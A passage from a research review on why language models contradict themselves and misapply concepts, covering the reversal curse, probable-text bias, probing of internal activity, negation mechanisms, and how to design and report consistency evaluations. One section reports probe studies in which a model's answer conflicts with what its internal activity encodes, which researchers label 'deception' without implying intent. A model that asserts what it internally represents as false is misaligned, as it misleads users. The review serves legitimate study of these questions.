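| Study | Evidence that the model has the concept | Information in the prompt | Main source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues, everyday stories | It recognizes what the person doesn't know | Complete | Concept misuse |
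| Singh | It sometimes identifies the right principle | Enough to work out an answer | Misuse and difficult calculations, hard to separate |
| Wu and Xiao, definition withheld | It knows the usual meaning of the word | Incomplete | Missing information |
| Drucker and Mahowald | It rejects many of its own counterexamples | Complete | A difficult task |

The evidence on newer models is mixed. Saxena and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and say larger ones may behave differently. Their basic test compared the probabilities of the possible answers without letting the models reason first, which puts a reasoning model such as GPT-oss-20B at a disadvantage.

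An extended version of Gu and colleagues' study covers 21 models, including GPT-5. GPT-5 was more than 95% accurate at judging what a person knew, but at least 30 points less accurate at predicting what she would do. OpenAI's older o1-preview did better, predicting behavior correctly 84.1% of the time.

GPT-5 did not have this trouble with a more traditional test in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which a character has a false belief about which container holds an object. It gave a probability of about 100% to the container that fit the character's belief and about 0% to the one that actually held the object. GPT-4o's answers varied much more. But stories of this kind are a standard psychological test, and a model may handle them well without doing as well on a scenario set in a supermarket.

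In Singh's study, the newer model carried out the right strategy more often, but it also made the classification error that the older one usually avoided. In the Counterexample Game, 69% of Opus 4.5's first counterexamples were judged valid, against 48% for the mixed group of models. The overall figures, 36% and 21%, are a less fair comparison because the mixed runs had five times as many rounds, and later counterexamples were usually worse. Opus also judged both sets of counterexamples, including its own.

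GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model in these studies, scored nearly perfectly when the prompt stated the redefinitions, which shows that it can apply a new meaning it is given, at least on fairly direct questions. Without the definitions, it made fewer errors than DeepSeek V4 Flash on every kind of word, but redefined common words accounted for a larger share of its errors (57 of 83, compared with 69 of 130 for DeepSeek). Greater ability reduced errors on ordinary words much more than errors caused by a missing definition.

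## Why do models contradict themselves and misapply concepts?

A model's misuse of a word is easy to explain when the prompt leaves out the word's special meaning. Errors are harder to explain when the model has all the information it needs, or has just answered the same question correctly in another form. Researchers have studied several possible explanations, including how models store what they learn, their preference for probable text, information that they have but don't use in their answers, and how they process words like "not". These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns of error.

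### Facts that work in only one direction

A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training text and adjusting its internal numbers after each prediction. If the text is "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", the adjustment makes the title more likely to follow her name, but it doesn't necessarily make her name more likely to follow the title.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models learn the other direction anyway. They trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented celebrities. In one group of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in another the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, so the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model then answered new questions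 correctly.

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model had not even partly learned the reverse. Given a description, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Yet models can reverse a statement without trouble when it appears in the prompt, so the failure lies in what they retain from training and not in their grasp of the logic. (The logic has limits too. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns, swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid inverse. A poodle is a dog, but a dog need not be a poodle.)

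Models show a similar gap with real facts. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified them 79% of the time. For the resulting 1,573 parent–child pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. Comparing 33% with 79%, as the abstract does, understates the gap, because GPT-4 had already named the parent in all 1,573 pairs. But this is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented celebrities, since the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training text contained. OpenAI may also have trained it to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

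The reversal curse produces a self-contradiction only when a description fits just one person, as "the director of *A Journey Through Time*" does, and the model names someone else. A model doesn't contradict itself by saying it doesn't know who Pfeiffer's son is, or even by naming someone other than Tom Cruise, because she could have two sons.

### What later work found about reversal

The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues used every training text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but the names intact, and got far better results on reversal tasks. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse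 in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data.

A model that passes these tests may still not have a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, so that they sometimes had to predict the first name in a fact from the second. Accuracy on reversed questions rose to between 17% and 100%, depending on the data and the method. When the researchers never hid the first name, it fell to 0% on all three datasets where they tried this. They also compared the internal activity for a fact with that for its reverse, and the two remained far apart. The models seemed to have stored two separate entries. (The comparison could detect only simple, linear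 links between them.)

If a model stores a fact separately in each direction, one version can change without the other. Berglund and colleagues cite a method by Meng and colleagues that edits facts inside a model, but only in one direction. After such an edit, a model could give the new answer to one question and the old answer to its reverse.

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate word order from meaning. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. Under the best training conditions, a model that had read only "A is the father of B" could answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time, so it had learned how "father" and "son" are related. Accuracy dropped sharply when the question ran from B back to A, so the order of the names caused most of the failures.

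The same experiments suggest that a rule, like a fact, can stay tied to particular wordings. Zhu and colleagues tested whether their models could complete "A is the father of B. B is the son of…" for names they had never seen. The models got 13.5% right when trained on one paragraph about each family, and 95.0% when trained on ten differently worded paragraphs. Part of the gain may come from the tenfold increase in text, but a model trained on only a few phrasings of a concept could plausibly learn to define it without learning to use it.

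Large models have usually stored far more facts than they can recall when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the text that originally preceded them, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% when asked ordinary questions. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones, but not when models could choose from a list, so they could recognize answers that they failed to produce. When models reasoned first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

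Those figures exaggerate the difference between storing and recalling. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions about the fact correctly more than half the time. Scattered errors would therefore produce some gap even in a model with no special difficulty recalling facts.

### Probable text against the rule

A model trained to predict text may drift towards the most probable text even when a task has only one right answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding these ciphers doesn't require judging how likely a message is.

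GPT-4 applied the same rule less accurately when the correct answer was improbable text. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

How common a task is also affected the results. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than one that shifts them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but decoded the same sentence from the 12-place cipher as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English and starts with a similar word, but it doesn't match the cipher text.

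These results are from 2023, and reasoning models do better. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it reasoned at greater length when the answer was improbable. On acronyms, it was almost perfect whether it had to use the first letter of each word or the second. But it needed far more reasoning for the second letters, the rarer task, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

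OpenAI has long since replaced both models, and neither set of results shows how large the effect is today. People might also find an improbable message harder to decode, since mistakes are easier to notice in a sentence that makes sense. But people who know the rule would rarely make the error of decoding the message as a fluent sentence about the apocalypse.

A preference for probable text could explain the kind of concept misuse that Mancoridis and colleagues found. Standard definitions of rhyme schemes are common in text, so the probable answer is also the correct one. When a model has to fill a gap in a new poem, the most probable word may not rhyme. If this explanation is right, the wrong word should usually be more probable than the words that rhyme, which anyone with access to the model's probabilities could check.

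It is hard to separate what a model favors in general from what the prompt gives it reason to say. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes separating them by giving a model strings of random letters and treating each of the 26 possible alphabet shifts as a candidate answer. The letters encode nothing, so no shift has more evidence than another, and any shift the model favors across many strings reflects its own preference.

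### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model might also represent the right answer internally and give a different one. To look for such cases, researchers train a probe on the model's internal activity. They show the model many statements or answers already labelled as true or false, and record its activity for each one as a list of numbers, **h**. The probe then calculates

P(true) = σ(**w** · **h** + b),

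where **w** · **h** is a weighted sum of those numbers and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights **w** and the constant b so that the results match the labels as closely as possible. The test is whether the probe also gets new statements right.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the direct answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one example, a model's direct answer was that the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe correctly indicated that he is not. The table gives the accuracy of both methods, and of a weighted average of the two, for GPT-J.

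| Questions | Direct answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false claims (CREAK) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

It is tempting to conclude that the model knew the truth and said something else. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was, and found that most of them had a duller explanation. They distinguish three kinds:

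- In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure. The probe's advantage is that its confidence better reflects its chance of being right.
- In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do well on different questions. This is why combining them helps.
- In what they call "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong.

Confident disagreements were rare on the yes/no and science questions. Only the true and false claims produced a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many mistakes on those claims. The models' direct answers to them were about as accurate as guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt could have changed the results considerably.

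They also say that their "deception" label implies no intent. To lie, a speaker must believe one thing and choose to assert another. They consider a confident probe and a contrary answer necessary for lying, but not sufficient. Two conflicting answers are weaker evidence still, because sampling, forgetting the reverse of a fact or overlooking a "not" can each produce them even when the model conceals no belief.

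A probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the information either. The probe learns from labelled examples, which the model didn't have when it answered directly. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL the same kind of training, its direct answers became more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points.

### Truth, falsehood and impossibility inside a model

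A model's internal activity could contain a signal for statements that make no sense together even if it has no reliable signal for truth. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The 85 test statements came from 17 philosophical examples, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Each example had several wordings and a similar but coherent counterpart, such as a square drawn inside a circle.

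The model had to label each of 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It called 58 of them paradoxical, including half of the direct contradictions, and got 55.3% of the labels right. A probe that only had to separate coherent statements from the rest had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two groups) of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model's own labels. Probes based on the length or vocabulary of the statements did little better than chance.

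Some of that internal signal held up when the wording changed. Lee kept all versions of an example together in either the training set or the test set, so the probe was never tested on a rewording of a statement it had trained on. The signal was absent at the input and strongest about halfway through the model's 34 layers. Lee acknowledges a flaw in the design. Every coherent statement was a specially written counterpart, so the probe may partly have learned to recognize counterparts.

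Lee's statements did not include ordinary falsehoods such as "soy sauce is gluten-free", so the study can't show whether a model represents them differently from contradictions such as "this figure is a square and a circle". *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*, cited earlier, claims that it does. A direction here is a pattern of activity like the one that a probe's weights pick out. If the claim is right, a probe for contradictions could miss a coherent falsehood, and vice versa.

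The signal for truth is also least reliable on errors that a model repeats every time, which is where it would help most. The probes that Tan and colleagues trained in 2025 worked much less well on these errors than on errors that varied. A model that is consistently wrong may contain little correct information for a probe to find.

In at least one case, a right answer seems to appear partway through a model and then disappear. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that handles images, on judging which numbered dot a line would hit. The researchers read off which digit the model favoured at each of its 64 layers. The correct digit, 1, briefly led in the middle layers, with a probability of 0.40 to 0.50, but later layers replaced it with the mistaken answer that people tend to give. When the sentence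 to complete was instead "The topmost dot is the", 1 still led at the last layer, with a probability of 0.94.

The researchers suggest that the late layers override a correct answer when the task is a visual judgment. But 1 was the correct digit for both sentences, and it may just be a common early guess. Repeating the test with a different correct digit would show whether the model had worked out the answer. In Zhu and colleagues' less successful family models, the correct name also became more probable in the later layers and then less probable in the last ones.

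### What happens to the word "not"

Negation gives the clearest view so far of how a contradiction arises inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), the study described earlier, models changed a correct answer only 28.9–62.6% of the time when "not" was added to the question. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 60.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48.0%, so the problem is not confined to small models.

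The open models in the study repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. We would expect the opposite if these contradictions came from guessing. A model that is confident Madrid is the capital of Spain should easily avoid Madrid when asked for a city that is not the capital. Repeated sampling, which looks for unstable answers, may miss this kind of error.

To find the cause, the researchers changed parts of the models' internal activity and checked how this affected the answers. Their main results come from cases where Gemma 3 12B handled the negation correctly. They found that "not" shifts the model's activity in a similar way from one question to the next. When they removed this shift, the model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so the shift helps cause the change in answer.

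Later layers then retrieve less information about the original answer, strengthen the general category (a city), and promote a member of that category the model often defaults to, such as Paris. None of these steps reliably checks which answer the question has ruled out. A model that tends to answer Paris whenever it is asked for a city that isn't the capital will do badly when the question is about France. The data fit this account, since models changed their answers much less often when the original answer was also their usual answer to negated questions.

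When the model failed, the same mechanism operated, but too weakly. In successful cases, negating the question reduced the share of attention that one answer-retrieving component gave to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. In failed cases, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. When the researchers doubled the changes that negation caused in a selected set of neurons, the model abandoned its original answer in 41.4% of the failed cases. More than half of the failures remained, so weak suppression in these neurons can't be the whole cause.

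The study contrasts this with people, who seem to recall the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. That comparison relies on earlier psychological research, because the study did not give people the same questions.

They also designed a training method that makes larger corrections when the model is more confident. It raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on the kind of question used in training, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on five other benchmarks, with little loss of general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share slightly more, but the model learned to fall back on a few stock answers. When the original answer was already a stock answer, fine-tuning cut the share changed from 34.2% to 18.8%, so a model can score high on negation and still have the original fault.

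Models also have trouble with unfinished events. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on texts in which, for example, a storm destroyed the frame of a building before the roof was on. Most did badly at recognizing that the builder hadn't finished the job, but did well with interrupted actions like running, where someone who was running has run even if they were interrupted. This could be because the models process the interruption poorly, or because they tend to answer that whatever someone was doing got done.

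### Which explanation fits which error?

If a model's knowledge is tied to particular wording, that could explain why it contradicts itself when it answers reworded questions from memory. It can't explain errors when the prompt includes all the information needed, as in Gu and Chen's logic questions or the story about the moldy chips. It could explain only some concept misuse, where training has given the model a definition but little practice in applying it.

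A preference for probable text fits concept misuse better than it fits contradiction, especially when a model has to write something unusual or use a common word in a new sense. It can also produce contradictions when the correct answers to two versions of a question differ in how likely they are as text. Poor handling of negation applies mainly to contradictions, but it doesn't account for all of them, since Imel and Qi found inconsistent probabilities for opposite claims that contained no "not".

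The idea of unused information best fits the theory-of-mind results, since Llama's predictions improved greatly when Saxena and colleagues reminded it of its own earlier answer. But this idea doesn't explain why the model failed to use the information it had. The reason could be a preference for probable text or a component that suppresses an answer too weakly.

A researcher could separate these causes by training an open model on invented facts and an invented concept, such as a new verse form, and controlling every wording in which they appear. She would then collect the model's errors and change one thing at a time.

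| Change | Explanation that predicts fewer errors |
|---|---|
| Put the fact or rule in the prompt | Knowledge tied to wording |
| Keep the rule but choose cases where the right answer is common text | Preference for probable text |
| Replace "not" with an affirmative phrase that means the same | Weak negation |
| Strengthen the internal activity that a probe links to the right answer | Unused information |

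Each change needs a control. Putting a rule in the prompt also makes its words more probable in the answer, so some prompts should contain the same words without stating the rule. Strengthening one pattern of activity should have more effect than strengthening a random pattern by the same amount. Because an error can have several causes, the researcher should also combine the changes. For example, if supplying the rule helps only when the right answer is common text, both storage and probability are involved.

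When a model reasons before answering, conflicting answers could come from different reasoning or from the last step. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a design that can distinguish the two. For each of 30 cases, the researchers sampled five beginnings of the model's reasoning, then five probability estimates from each beginning. If estimates that share a beginning agree with each other but differ from the rest, the reasoning caused the disagreement. If they differ just as much among themselves, the disagreement arose after their shared beginning.

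## How should an evaluation measure and report these errors?

Random variation, a badly reworded question or a grading mistake can each make a model appear to contradict itself, so a test has to rule them out. Suppose a research team wants to measure how often a model contradicts itself when a question is negated. The team writes 500 yes/no questions about 40 concepts and pairs each with its negation. It then must make several choices, each of which can change the result.

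### Which answers must agree?

The questions "Is the switch on?" and "Is the switch off?" must have opposite answers only if they refer to the same switch at the same moment and the switch has no third position. Imel and Qi therefore fixed the object and the time in each of their artificial cases.

Some rewordings are easier to justify than others. *FormInv* (2026), a method for testing mathematical reasoning, sorts them into three groups. In the first, a rule of proof guarantees that the meaning stays the same, as when √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x. The second group, which includes synonyms and the passive voice, preserves meaning only in suitable contexts. Changes in the third, such as replacing "iff" (if and only if) with "exactly when", need a person to check them. Even Gu and Chen's passive-voice control, "Is the ground made wet?", differs slightly from the original question because it suggests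 that something wetted the ground.

The team should also report the score for each kind of relation separately. GPT-5.4-mini scored 100% on De Morgan's laws in Gu and Chen's test, 90% on rewritten quantifiers and 72.4% on contrapositives, so an average would depend heavily on how many questions of each kind the test contained.

In the example, reviewers reject 20 of the 500 pairs because both questions could reasonably get the same answer. That leaves 480.

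### Separating noise from wording

The team asks each question in its original form, in a neutral rewording and in negated form, and asks every version twice. Suppose these are the results:

| Comparison | Answers that conflict |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, asked twice | 6% |
| Original and rewording | 9% |
| Original and negation | 16% |

The first row shows that the model changes its answer 6% of the time when nothing in the prompt changes, so only 3 points of the 9% can be attributed to wording. Without that row, the team might blame the wording for all 9%. Negation accounts for at most 7 more points.

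The 3 points do not mean that wording affects only 3% of the questions. If the model says yes with probability p to one version and q to the other, two answers to the first version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One answer to each version will differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from this leaves

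(p − q)².

An average of 0.03 could mean that rewording completely reverses the answers to 3% of the questions, or that it shifts the probability of "yes" by about 17 points on every question.

The subtraction can also make an erratic model look stable. If rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 60% to 40%, the model's more likely answer reverses, but its disagreement rate is only 4 points higher across the two wordings than on identical prompts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran into this problem in a pilot for *JudgeSense*, which tests how rewording affects models that judge text. A wrong setting made a judge so erratic that the effect of wording disappeared. They now interpret a result only if the judge agrees with itself at least 90% of the time on identical prompts.

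Switching off randomness makes repeated runs much more stable. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with randomness off, only 0.7% to 2.7% of items changed between identical runs of three systems. Rewording the prompts caused 11 to 58 times as much variation, measured by standard deviation. Repeating identical prompts would therefore have made these systems look much more stable than they were. If people will use the model with randomness on, the team should also test it that way.

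Comparison with a neutral rewording matters because almost any edit can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias. On another set of medical questions, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the models' random variation, but 12 were no longer significant when the researchers compared them with the effects of paraphrasing. That set contained only 100 patient descriptions, so the comparison may have missed some real effects.

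The control should change about as much text as the edit under test, so a negation that adds one word needs a control that changes about one word. Yang and colleagues found that, on one question about whether patients could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers, while paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

They also checked that their method could detect an effect that was certain to exist. After swapping the patient's gender, they asked "Is this patient male?", and two Llama models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time.

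### Can a model grade the answers?

A script can grade yes/no answers, but longer ones usually need a person or a judge model, and judge models contradict themselves too. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same texts three times with identical prompts and settings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

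| Judge | Does a summary match its article? | Which conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Switching off randomness lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than it normally varied between runs, although Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that doing so hurts performance.

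Judges can also give inconsistent verdicts when the task changes form. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that some judges scored one response lower than another, then preferred the lower-scored response in a direct comparison. Some preferences were also circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Repeating a test with the same instructions will miss many of these problems. In the JudgeSense tests, Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It repeated its rating 99.8% of the time when the instructions stayed the same, but 79.2% when they were reworded. Switching to a different judge can change verdicts more than rerunning the same one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 76% agreement between different judges and 86% between repeated verdicts from one judge with randomness turned on.

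A judge can give very consistent verdicts and still judge poorly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges, including Qwen 3 8B, which had a repeat reliability of 0.992. But when choosing between two responses, Qwen 3 8B picked the one in the same position about 69% of the time, and it ranked third from last on a test with objectively correct answers. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) scores a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

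People should therefore grade a random sample of the answers from the actual test, without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people should grade each answer, so that the team can report how often the graders agree. A judge's good result on another benchmark isn't enough to show that it grades this test accurately. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges on a test of people's preferences, but twentieth on the test of correctness.

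Norman and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, alongside the raw agreement rate. They warn that 85% raw agreement on the preference test corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third. But at that level of chance agreement, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out cases where people called a tie, and the kappa may include them, which could explain much of the difference. An evaluation should calculate both figures on the same cases.

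### Balancing the answers

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark after reviewers found serious faults. The correct answer came first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked perfect. In one task, a rewording also swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", which made every judge look less consistent than it was. The new version shows each pair in both orders.

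Pairing questions with their negations balances the correct answers between yes and no, but the team should still report accuracy separately for each answer. When a model judges its own writing, half of the questions should ask whether the text has the required property and half whether it lacks it. Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests did not include this precaution.

### What do the filters remove?

Suppose the model refuses to answer at least one question in 50 of the team's 480 valid pairs and gives an unreadable answer in another 30. If 64 of the remaining 400 pairs contain a contradiction, the reported rate is 16%. The rate over all 480 pairs would be 13.3% if none of the missing pairs contained a contradiction, and 30% if all of them did. A reader can work out this range only if the team reports how many pairs each filter removed.

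Losses can be much larger in practice. When judging which of two passages was more relevant, Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the requests in JudgeSense and gave unusable output for 22.4%. Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals and unusable output separately because they are different kinds of failure. They also publish results with and without the 90% rule. Without it, the average loss of agreement from rewording fell from 18.1 to 15.8 points on coherence but rose from 3.4 to 3.9 on relevance.

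If a test of concept misuse counts only the concepts that a model first defined correctly, two models may be scored on different concepts. The team should therefore also compare them on the concepts that both defined correctly.

### How much information do 400 questions contain?

The 400 remaining pairs cover 40 concepts, with 10 pairs each. If a model misunderstands one concept, it will probably fail on several of that concept's pairs, so the pairs are not 400 independent pieces of evidence. With m pairs per concept and a correlation of r between results on the same concept, the effective sample size is

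n / [1 + (m − 1)r].

If r is 0.3, this is 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 400 / 3.7, or about 108. The usual 95% margin of error for the 16% contradiction rate would be 3.6 points with 400 independent pairs, but is 6.9 points with 108.

Negated pairs conflicted 7 points more often than reworded ones. If the two rates vary independently, the margin of error for that difference is about 4.6 points with 400 independent pairs and 8.8 points with 108. A team that ignored the correlation would use the smaller margin and report an effect of negation, although the data are compatible with no effect. The 3-point effect of rewording would be uncertain even with 400 independent pairs.

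Writing more questions about the same concepts helps very little.

| Concepts | Pairs per concept | Total pairs | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 108 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 119 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 182 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

Pairs about 40 concepts can't provide more information than about 133 independent pairs, no matter how many the team writes. *DeFAb* (2026), a dataset for testing scientific reasoning, handles this by treating each family of related tasks as one unit when it calculates uncertainty.

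The same problem arises when a study generalises about models, because models from one developer share data and training methods. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges from eight developers, seven of them from a single developer. If they had treated the judges as independent, they would have found a practically meaningful effect of wording on all four tasks. After they allowed for similarities between judges from the same developer, only two of those effects remained. They also cite an estimate by Kohli that the verdicts of nine leading judges contain only about as much information as two independent votes.

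### Combining accuracy and consistency in one score

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, propose a way to show accuracy and consistency together. For each question, they calculate the share of its versions that a model answers correctly, so a model gets no credit for repeating the same wrong answer. Minimum-consistency accuracy, or MCA(c), is the proportion of questions for which that share is at least c. MCA(1.0) counts a question only if the model gets every version right. Plotting MCA(c) for every c from 0 to 1 gives the consistency–accuracy relation (CAR) curve.

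Suppose two models each answer five versions of each of ten questions, and both get 80% of the answers right. The steady model gets eight questions right in every version and the other two wrong in every version. The erratic model gets four questions right in all five versions, another four right in four versions, and the last two right in only two versions.

| | MCA(0.2) | MCA(0.4) | MCA(0.6) | MCA(0.8) | MCA(1.0) | CORE |
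|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.66 |
| Erratic model | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0.69 |

Cavalin and colleagues tested eight small models, four of them fine-tuned on medical text, by putting the answer options of each multiple-choice question in ten different orders. These are three of their results on MedQA, the set of medical exam questions:

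| Model | Accuracy, one order | Average over all orders | MCA(1.0) | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medllama3-v20 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 40.4% | 0.452 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 70.3% | 65.9% | 33.2% | 0.424 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.6% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 0.318 |

Bio-Medical-Llama is almost 14 points more accurate than the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the usual test. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a higher MCA(1.0), the share of questions a model answers correctly in every order of the options. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, which matters to someone who needs answers that don't depend on the order. MCA(1.0) normally falls as a test adds versions of each question, so scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of versions.

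The last column shows the Consistency-Oriented Robustness Estimate (CORE), which is meant to summarise the whole curve. CORE multiplies the area under the curve by a measure of how close the curve is to a flat line at 100%. That measure uses dynamic time warping, which can stretch one curve to match another, but stretching makes no difference when the target is flat.

CORE turns out to say very little about consistency. With M versions per question and evenly spaced values of c, adding up the points on the curve counts each correct answer once. The closeness measure is then simply the average accuracy μ, and

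CORE = μ × [μ + (1 − MCA(1.0)) / 2M].

This is close to μ². The small remaining term rises as MCA(1.0) falls, so at the same average accuracy, the model that gets fewer questions right in every version scores higher. This is why the erratic model gets 0.69 and the steady model 0.66. The formula matches the published CORE values to within 0.004 on two of the four benchmarks, MMLU-Redux and TruthfulQA. On the other two, it differs by as much as 0.08, perhaps because the calculation differed. Reporting average accuracy and MCA(1.0) together is more informative than reporting CORE, and easier to understand.

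### Asking whether a claim can be verified and refuted

Asking a model "Is this true?" forces it to answer yes or no. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) describes bilateral evaluation, in which the model is asked in two separate requests whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. The table shows how often each combination of answers occurred on claims based on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

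| Can the model verify it? | Can it refute it? | Interpretation | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 22.8% | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | False | 35.7% | 26.6% |
| Yes | Yes | Inconsistent | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| No | No | Undecided | 10.6% | 20.0% |

Allen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two sets of 400 claims, half of them true. Compared with a single true-or-false question, bilateral evaluation raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims, by about 6 points. But it gave a definite verdict on only about 54% of the claims, whereas the single question always produced one. It also used about twice as much text. Allen and colleagues say it took roughly twice as long, but their timings are closer to three times as long.

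The two F1 scores cover different claims, because the bilateral score leaves out every claim without a definite verdict. On SimpleQA, the larger models scored 0.736 with the bilateral method, which decided 58.4% of the claims, and 0.657 with the single question. If we treat these scores as rough accuracies, the bilateral method would give 430 correct verdicts, 154 wrong ones and no verdict on the other 416 claims out of 1,000. The single question would give 657 correct verdicts and 343 wrong ones. If both methods did equally well on the claims that the bilateral method decided, the single question would be right on only about 55% of the rest. So the bilateral method may be good at identifying claims where the model is little better than guessing. A fairer test would let the single-question method skip the same number of claims, choosing those where the model's stated confidence is lowest.

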